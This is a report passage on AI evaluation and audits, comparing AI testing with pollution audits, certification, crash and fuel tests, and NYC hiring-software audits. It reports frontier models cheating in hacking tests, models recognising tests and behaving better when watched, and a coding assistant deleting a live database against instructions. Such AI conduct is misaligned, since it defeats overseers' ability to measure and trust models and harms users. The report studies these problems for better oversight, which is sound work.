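Contamination, where a model has been trained on the test questions, makes its score too high. A test is saturated when so many models get nearly everything right that the remaining differences in their scores are mostly noise. An evaluator would need about 2,300 questions to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a model with a true accuracy of 98% from one at 99%. The Network thought the maths and reading tests in its first exercise were probably already saturated, but used them because it was studying how to test together.

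Tests of long tasks can run out of hard questions too. METR's collection of 228 software tasks has only five that would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. An estimate for a model that can do several days' work therefore depends on so few tasks that one broken task could change it a lot.

Hiding the questions is the usual remedy for contamination. In July, NIST launched a programme called *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* (NIST, 2026), in which outside organisations provide NIST with datasets that nobody else can see. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them on the hidden data and plans to publish the scores with their margins of error. AITE started with results from one model and three tests, which involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually.

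Keeping test data hidden prevents contamination, but a hidden test can measure the wrong thing as easily as a public one. NIST's *FAQs* warn that users shouldn't expect similar results on new data and tasks, and that a result isn't an endorsement. None of the first tests concerns a danger such as hacking or deception, so AITE for now shows how to run a blind test but provides no evidence that any system is safe.

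### When models cheat or recognise the test

An evaluator also has to know how a model got its result. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat in hacking tests, by breaking the rules or taking a shortcut the task shouldn't allow. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others. Asking the models afterwards helped little, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

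Cheating made one of METR's time-horizon estimates almost useless. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent set-up. The model's time horizon, meaning the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, depended on how METR counted the runs in which it detected cheating.

| How METR counts runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
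|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR didn't trust any of these figures. It relied instead on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of others. A less experienced evaluator, or one whose contract required a number, might simply have reported 11.3 hours.

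Models also show signs of recognising that they are being tested. In the English tests of fraud and leaks, Seah and colleagues counted at least seven instances where an agent seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation. These agents sometimes carried out a harmful action anyway, while warning against doing so in the real world. METR saw substantial test awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI reported more signs of it in November in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra.

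Cheating tends to make a model look more capable than it is, so a regulator worried about dangerous abilities will err on the side of caution. But test awareness may make a model look better behaved than it is, which is the more dangerous error. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 10% of situations of a certain kind, but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of the tests, evaluators will see harm in 4% of all tests. If the next version recognises 90%, they will see harm in 1%, and the developer can report a large improvement although the model behaves no better in real use.

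Nobody knows how often this happens. As the third exercise showed, awareness doesn't always lead to good behaviour, but it makes a clean result harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer problems, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

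Careful evaluators can limit the damage from models cheating on tests. UK AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes its capability results, and as far as it knows, none of those results involved successful cheating. A pass is much weaker evidence if nobody has read the transcripts, and a buyer can't tell from the score whether anyone has.

### Standardise now or wait?

It would therefore be reasonable to delay standards until measurement improves. An official standard gives authority to a test, which may be unwarranted, and the test becomes hard to replace once buyers rely on it. If the Network had fixed a budget of 2.5 million tokens in July 2025, it would have had good evidence for that number, but evaluators who followed it would have been underestimating new models within months.

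But measurement may never stabilise while developers release new models several times a year. Waiting also wouldn't keep weak tests out of use. xAI's safety policy and China's rules already include pass marks, and buyers will keep comparing whatever scores suppliers give them.

The alternative is to standardise how evaluators run and report tests, while leaving the choice of tasks and pass marks open. The Network mostly does this in its joint guide. According to the AI Security Institute, Canada's institute has proposed that evaluators explain their purpose and methods as openly as possible but withhold dangerous details, such as data on biological weapons or ways around safeguards.

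The joint exercises support this approach. Singapore and the US resolved their disagreement about the maths test because both had kept records that the other could read. A rule that evaluators must report results at several budgets would still have worked when better models arrived, unlike a rule that set the budget. Evaluators could also report how often their AI marker agrees with people, whether they confirmed that each task is solvable, and how they counted runs that involved cheating. They could do all of this without agreeing on what level of danger is unacceptable.

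The weakness of standard reports is that an evaluator can fully and accurately report the results of a bad test. A full and honest account of the original τ-bench would still have shown an agent that did nothing scoring above one that tried. A buyer without technical staff may see a complete report and assume that the system did well, or that the test was a good one. Standard reports are worth having now because they would help experts find such faults, but they would give a government no basis for a pass mark, which needs evidence that systems above it cause less harm than systems below it.

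### From the laboratory to real use

Evidence that test results predict behaviour in ordinary use is mostly missing, because evaluators and customers use different systems under different conditions. In some of its hacking tests, the AI Security Institute switches off the developer's filters and gives the model open access to the internet. The results indicate what the underlying model can do and what might happen if the filters failed, but not what an ordinary customer will experience.

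A test environment can also make a system look worse than it is. In the third exercise, a simulated version of the programming site GitHub didn't accept a common type of search, so agents that searched in the normal way failed. They might have succeeded on the real site.

Tests can also miss harmful behaviour that is rare per task but frequent at the scale of real use. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful once in 10,000 tasks. A test with 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing this, but if customers give the agent a million tasks a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. Evaluators can't fix this by running the test more carefully, though they can look for the conditions that make harm more likely and test those more often.

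NIST's ARIA programme studies AI systems as people use them. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a combination of model testing, attempts to break safeguards and field trials. In the pilot, NIST assessed applications through annotated conversations and questionnaires for the testers, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. People who know they are in a trial may behave differently from customers, but they will ask for things that no benchmark writer thought of.

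Rabanser and colleagues mention real failures, including one in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Such cases prove that a system can do well in its developer's own assessments and still fail badly in use, but they don't show how often this happens or whether systems with better scores fail less. To find out, someone would have to count the serious failures per million tasks after release for several models with known test results. Developers and their largest customers have the records to do this, but safety institutes mostly don't.

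## Studies of audits and product tests: when compliance brings real safety

In older fields, researchers have measured the harm that remains after a factory or a product passes its checks. The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial that economists ran on the auditors of polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Auditors visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report their readings to the state regulator. Each plant chooses its auditor and pays the fee. The High Court, which created the system, added safeguards against this conflict of interest. Audit teams had to hold relevant degrees and be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator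 could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these safeguards had largely failed. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them.

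The researchers and the regulator took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly gave about half of them a new arrangement for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of from the plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
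- In the second year, the fee depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

At the plants that still hired their own auditors, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a very low reading would have looked suspicious. Under the new arrangement, these false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

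Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in the readings. The researchers measured it in a separate survey about six months after the last audit visits, so the result doesn't depend on the auditors' reports. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, presumably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more truthfully about plants assigned to them than about plants that had hired them. This suggests that the old system's main fault was its incentives, not its auditors. Accreditation alone may therefore not be enough to keep AI auditors honest, since Gujarat's auditors already had certificates.

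The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy pay helped, and they argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeat checks do little to deter lenient auditors who can count on plants to rehire them, and a randomly assigned auditor may still invent readings if the fee doesn't cover taking samples.

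Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not hold in other industries or countries. Gujarat's regulator had real power, which is one reason to take this caution seriously. It could have a plant's electricity cut off, and its files on the plants in the study recorded 4,269 warnings, penalties and other actions after inspections between 2008 and 2011. More honest reports might have changed much less if nobody had been ready to act on them.

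### Certificates that firms follow well or badly

The effects of management certificates are harder to study because firms choose whether to get one, and well-run firms may be more likely to apply, as with Cyber Essentials.

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, dealt with this by matching. They estimated each company's chance of adopting the ISO 9001 quality standard from its characteristics, then compared adopters with non-adopters that had similar estimated chances. They had many non-adopters to choose from, because adoptions made up only about 0.6% of the yearly records they used for these estimates. Their final sample contained nearly 1,000 companies in California.

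The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards, and those that survived grew faster in sales and employment. The results on injuries, which are closer to a safety standard's purpose, were weaker. Adopters became more likely to report no injuries, but the total cost of injuries didn't clearly change.

Matching can only account for differences the researchers can observe. A company whose owner privately expects to close next year won't spend that year and a six-figure sum on a certificate, so some of the difference in survival probably comes from differences that existed before certification. The finding still favours ISO 9001 and is more convincing than a survey of satisfied certificate holders, but it is mostly evidence about business success.

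A less encouraging 2011 study by Aravind and Christmann came close to measuring decoupling directly. It examined ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO 9001. According to Ferron Vilchez (2016), it found that certified firms that put little time or money into maintaining the system had environmental results statistically no different from those of uncertified firms.

Comparing careful and careless certificate holders removes one kind of self-selection, because all of them chose to get certified. But firms that work hard at the standard may already have cared more about pollution, and their better results could owe more to that attitude than to ISO 14001. The result for the careless firms is harder to dismiss, and it matters more to buyers, who see the same certificate from both kinds of firm.

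It also suggests that a certificate may become less informative as more buyers demand it. Suppose firms that follow a standard carefully cut their emissions by 10% and the rest cut nothing. While only enthusiasts apply, perhaps 80% of certificate holders are careful, and the average cut is 8%. Once large customers insist on the certificate, reluctant firms apply too. If the careful share falls to 20%, the average cut falls to 2%, even though the standard and the audits are unchanged. Good results from early, voluntary adopters of an AI testing framework would therefore be a poor guide to its effect as a condition of sale.

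### A crash test and a fuel test

Product tests seem less open to this problem, because a crash test measures whether a car protects the dummy. But manufacturers can still design their products to do well on the test.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), funded by American car insurers, runs a crash test that imitates the front corner of a car hitting a tree or pole. According to Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, a quarter of the car's width on the driver's side strikes a rigid barrier at 64 km/h (40 mph). IIHS then rates the car on how well the cabin held up, how much force the dummy took, and how well the belts and airbags worked. The Day's *IIHS considers adding front passenger protection ratings* (2016) reports that 13 carmakers changed the structure of 97 models after the test began, and that almost three-quarters of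 these models then earned a good rating.

In 2016, IIHS repeated its driver's-side crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had good driver's-side ratings. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, earned a good rating, and the others ranged from acceptable to poor, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). Some manufacturers had apparently strengthened the driver's side, which IIHS rated, and done little to the other.

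IIHS responded by making the passenger side a separate test in 2017. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) describes two small changes: engineers added a second dummy and reversed the side that hit the barrier. None of the midsize cars in the first group had a poor or marginal structure. In a later round, five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. The rounds covered different models, so they aren't a clean before-and-after comparison, but the direction is what one would expect if carmakers respond to what IIHS measures.

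The original test was still useful, though, because a driver's side that survives a corner crash in the laboratory will probably survive one on the road. Another IIHS test, in which a barrier hits the side of the car, provides good evidence for this. In 2011, Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund compared that test's ratings with deaths on American roads. Drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of cars rated poor, after adjustment for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight. Teoh and Lund worked for IIHS, which runs the test, and cautious people may prefer well-rated cars, but a 70% difference is large enough that these biases are unlikely to explain all of it.

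Europe's official fuel figures became much less accurate over time. The EU set binding emission targets for carmakers in 2009, and many member states tax cars according to their official emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared the official figures with drivers' records from the road. It estimated that new cars' real emissions of carbon dioxide, which rise and fall with fuel use, were about 9% above the official figure in 2001 and 42% above it in 2015.

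| Average new car in the EU | 2001 | 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official emissions of carbon dioxide | about 170 g/km | about 120 g/km | −29% |
| Gap between road and laboratory | 9% | 42% | |
| Implied emissions on the road | about 185 g/km | about 170 g/km | −8% |

More than two-thirds of the official improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. Carmakers could tape over gaps in the bodywork, pump up the tyres and run the test in a warm room, often within the rules. They also chose and paid the organisations that tested their cars, much as Gujarat's plants chose and paid their auditors.

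The EU introduced a more realistic test in 2017, and new cars now carry meters that record how much fuel they burn. Using data from these meters, the European Commission found that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 used roughly 20% more fuel than the new test's official figure. The gap is still large, but regulators can now measure it from real driving.

The cheapest way to pass the crash test is to add steel to the driver's side, which costs money but protects real drivers. Taping up the doors for the fuel test costs almost nothing and saves customers no fuel. For any AI test, it is also worth asking whether the easiest way to pass would improve safety outside the test. If a test includes questions about making pathogens, removing the relevant material from the model's training data would probably help outside the test too, but training the model to refuse the test's usual wording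 might not.

### New York's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias of AI software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Employers must also publish the results and notify applicants.

For the main calculation, the auditor divides the rate at which the software selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If the software passes 50% of men and 30% of women on to an interview, the ratio for women is 0.6. Under the American "four-fifths rule", which *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) discusses, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so it allows an employer to publish the 0.6 and keep using the software.

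A good ratio in a bias audit doesn't show that the software works, either. A program that picked applicants by lottery would get ratios close to 1 for every group, an excellent result. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions a reporter who tried an AI interview program and scored 6 out of 9 for English although she had answered only in German.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the documents that 391 employers should have published if they used hiring software covered by the law. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not use hiring software, and employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether theirs is covered. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posted no audit ignored its duty or had nothing to audit, and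 the "null" in the title refers to this ambiguity.

The state comptroller found in December 2025 that the city mostly couldn't tell them apart, though it should have been able to. The audit covered enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller's office called enforcement "ineffective", partly because the city handled complaints badly and reviewed compliance inaccurately. The city had found one problem among 32 companies, and the comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among the same 32 companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide.

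Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. If the city notices one violation in 17, a $1,500 fine costs an employer about $88 per violation on average, and the real chance of being caught is lower because the city never reviews most employers. But publishing an unflattering ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, so an employer that thinks only about money may well prefer not to publish. New York adopted one part of a working audit system, the duty to hire an independent auditor, without the checks that changed how auditors and plants behaved in Gujarat.

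### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Audits of the most capable AI models are newer and mostly voluntary. Anthropic publishes long reports on the risk of catastrophe from its models and has asked METR to review parts of them. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic concludes that the risk from misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend, is low. It bases this on several claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment it does know about. Its previous rating of the same risk was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

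Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but largely for a different reason. They credited the models' limited abilities more than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

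The reason a model is judged safe matters as much as the judgment itself. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion stops applying when Anthropic trains a more capable one, even if the company is just as careful as before. Good safeguards would offer somewhat longer-lasting protection. A purchasing form with a box for "external reviewer agrees that risk is low" would leave out both this distinction and METR's warning.

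METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low but found that the report didn't show it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey whose questions were too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a major field of research.

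In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but this time added that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by July. METR accepted the conclusion but criticised the case for it in all three reviews, which is decent evidence that it isn't simply approving what it receives. The reviews can't show that METR's judgement is right, because no catastrophe has happened and nobody can observe how close one was.

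Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. This is like an auditor in Gujarat reading a plant's paperwork without taking a sample. But the internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

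Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. It used similar rights much more freely in November. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive internal data on how far AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that the cuts were important. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the danger. The dilemma is real, but the company under review still decides how much of the evidence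 the public can see.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are usually too vague to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the investigators. On this view, an audit against today's standards would mostly confirm that a company had taken certain steps, without anyone yet knowing whether those steps are sufficient.

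### Which conditions carry over to AI

**Who chooses and pays the auditor** may be the hardest condition to copy. According to the White House's wording, the six companies that pledged to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026 will do the hiring themselves, like the plants in Gujarat that kept the old arrangement. Random assignment would remove the auditors' incentive to be lenient, but it requires interchangeable auditors. The Gujarat trial had between 34 and 42 audit firms, all measuring the same pollutants. AI has far fewer evaluators, and they specialise in different risks.

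Central payment transfers better to AI evaluation. A levy on developers could fund evaluators without letting any one company set their fees, and Duflo and colleagues' flat rate shows that the fee also has to cover the real cost of the work. METR avoids part of the problem because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But it can't do this work without access to the companies' models, which they let it use for free. METR has criticised Anthropic repeatedly and been given more access, so there is no sign yet that this dependence has softened its reviews, though a company that expected to look bad might never have invited METR.

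Repeat checks should be cheaper in AI than in Gujarat. A plant's emissions change between visits, whereas a developer can keep a copy of the exact model it tested. UK AISI paid an average of $10 per attempt in its long hacking tests, so at that rate an outsider could repeat 200 attempts for about $2,000. However, the checks would need to be more frequent. In Gujarat, where each reading had a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsified ten readings had about an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If a developer releases four models a year and outsiders recheck a random 20% of releases, it has a 41% chance of going a year without a check. With so few developers, it would make sense to recheck every major release.

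In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, an automatic filter meant to stop dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. The company said it hadn't noticed the gap earlier. An outsider who sent the system a few forbidden requests every month, without warning, might have found the problem much sooner.

Repeat checks verify less in AI, though. In Gujarat, the second reading measured pollution, which is the harm itself. Rerunning a hacking test can confirm that the developer reported its score honestly, but not that the score predicts harm.

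Checking honesty also takes people. In October Anthropic gave METR researchers the same access to information as its employees, which goes well beyond reading a report. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who called this a real step but objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He compared the arrangement with large banks, which have teams of resident examiners. Suzu Labs works in AI security and may gain from stricter audits, but the comparison seems fair.

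**Outcome measures** carry over to AI only in part. Researchers could compare crash ratings with deaths because thousands of people die on the roads every year, but nobody can make that comparison for catastrophes that have never happened. The closest equivalent to Europe's fuel meters would be a count of smaller failures after release, which outsiders could check against a sample of the developer's logs. People would still have to judge whether fewer small failures mean a lower risk of disaster, and customers' privacy would limit what outsiders could read.

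**Changing the test** is the easiest condition for AI evaluators to adopt, since writing new questions costs less than crashing cars. Evaluators usually write a new test because models have outgrown the old one, so they tend to make it harder. IIHS repeated its driver-side crash on the passenger side. The test was no harder, but carmakers hadn't expected it, and six of the seven SUVs fell short of a good rating. An evaluator could do something similar by asking for the same dangerous help in another language, through a different tool or in a less familiar format. If a model refuses 98% of requests in the published version and 70% in the unannounced one, some of the model's apparent safety is limited to the published test.
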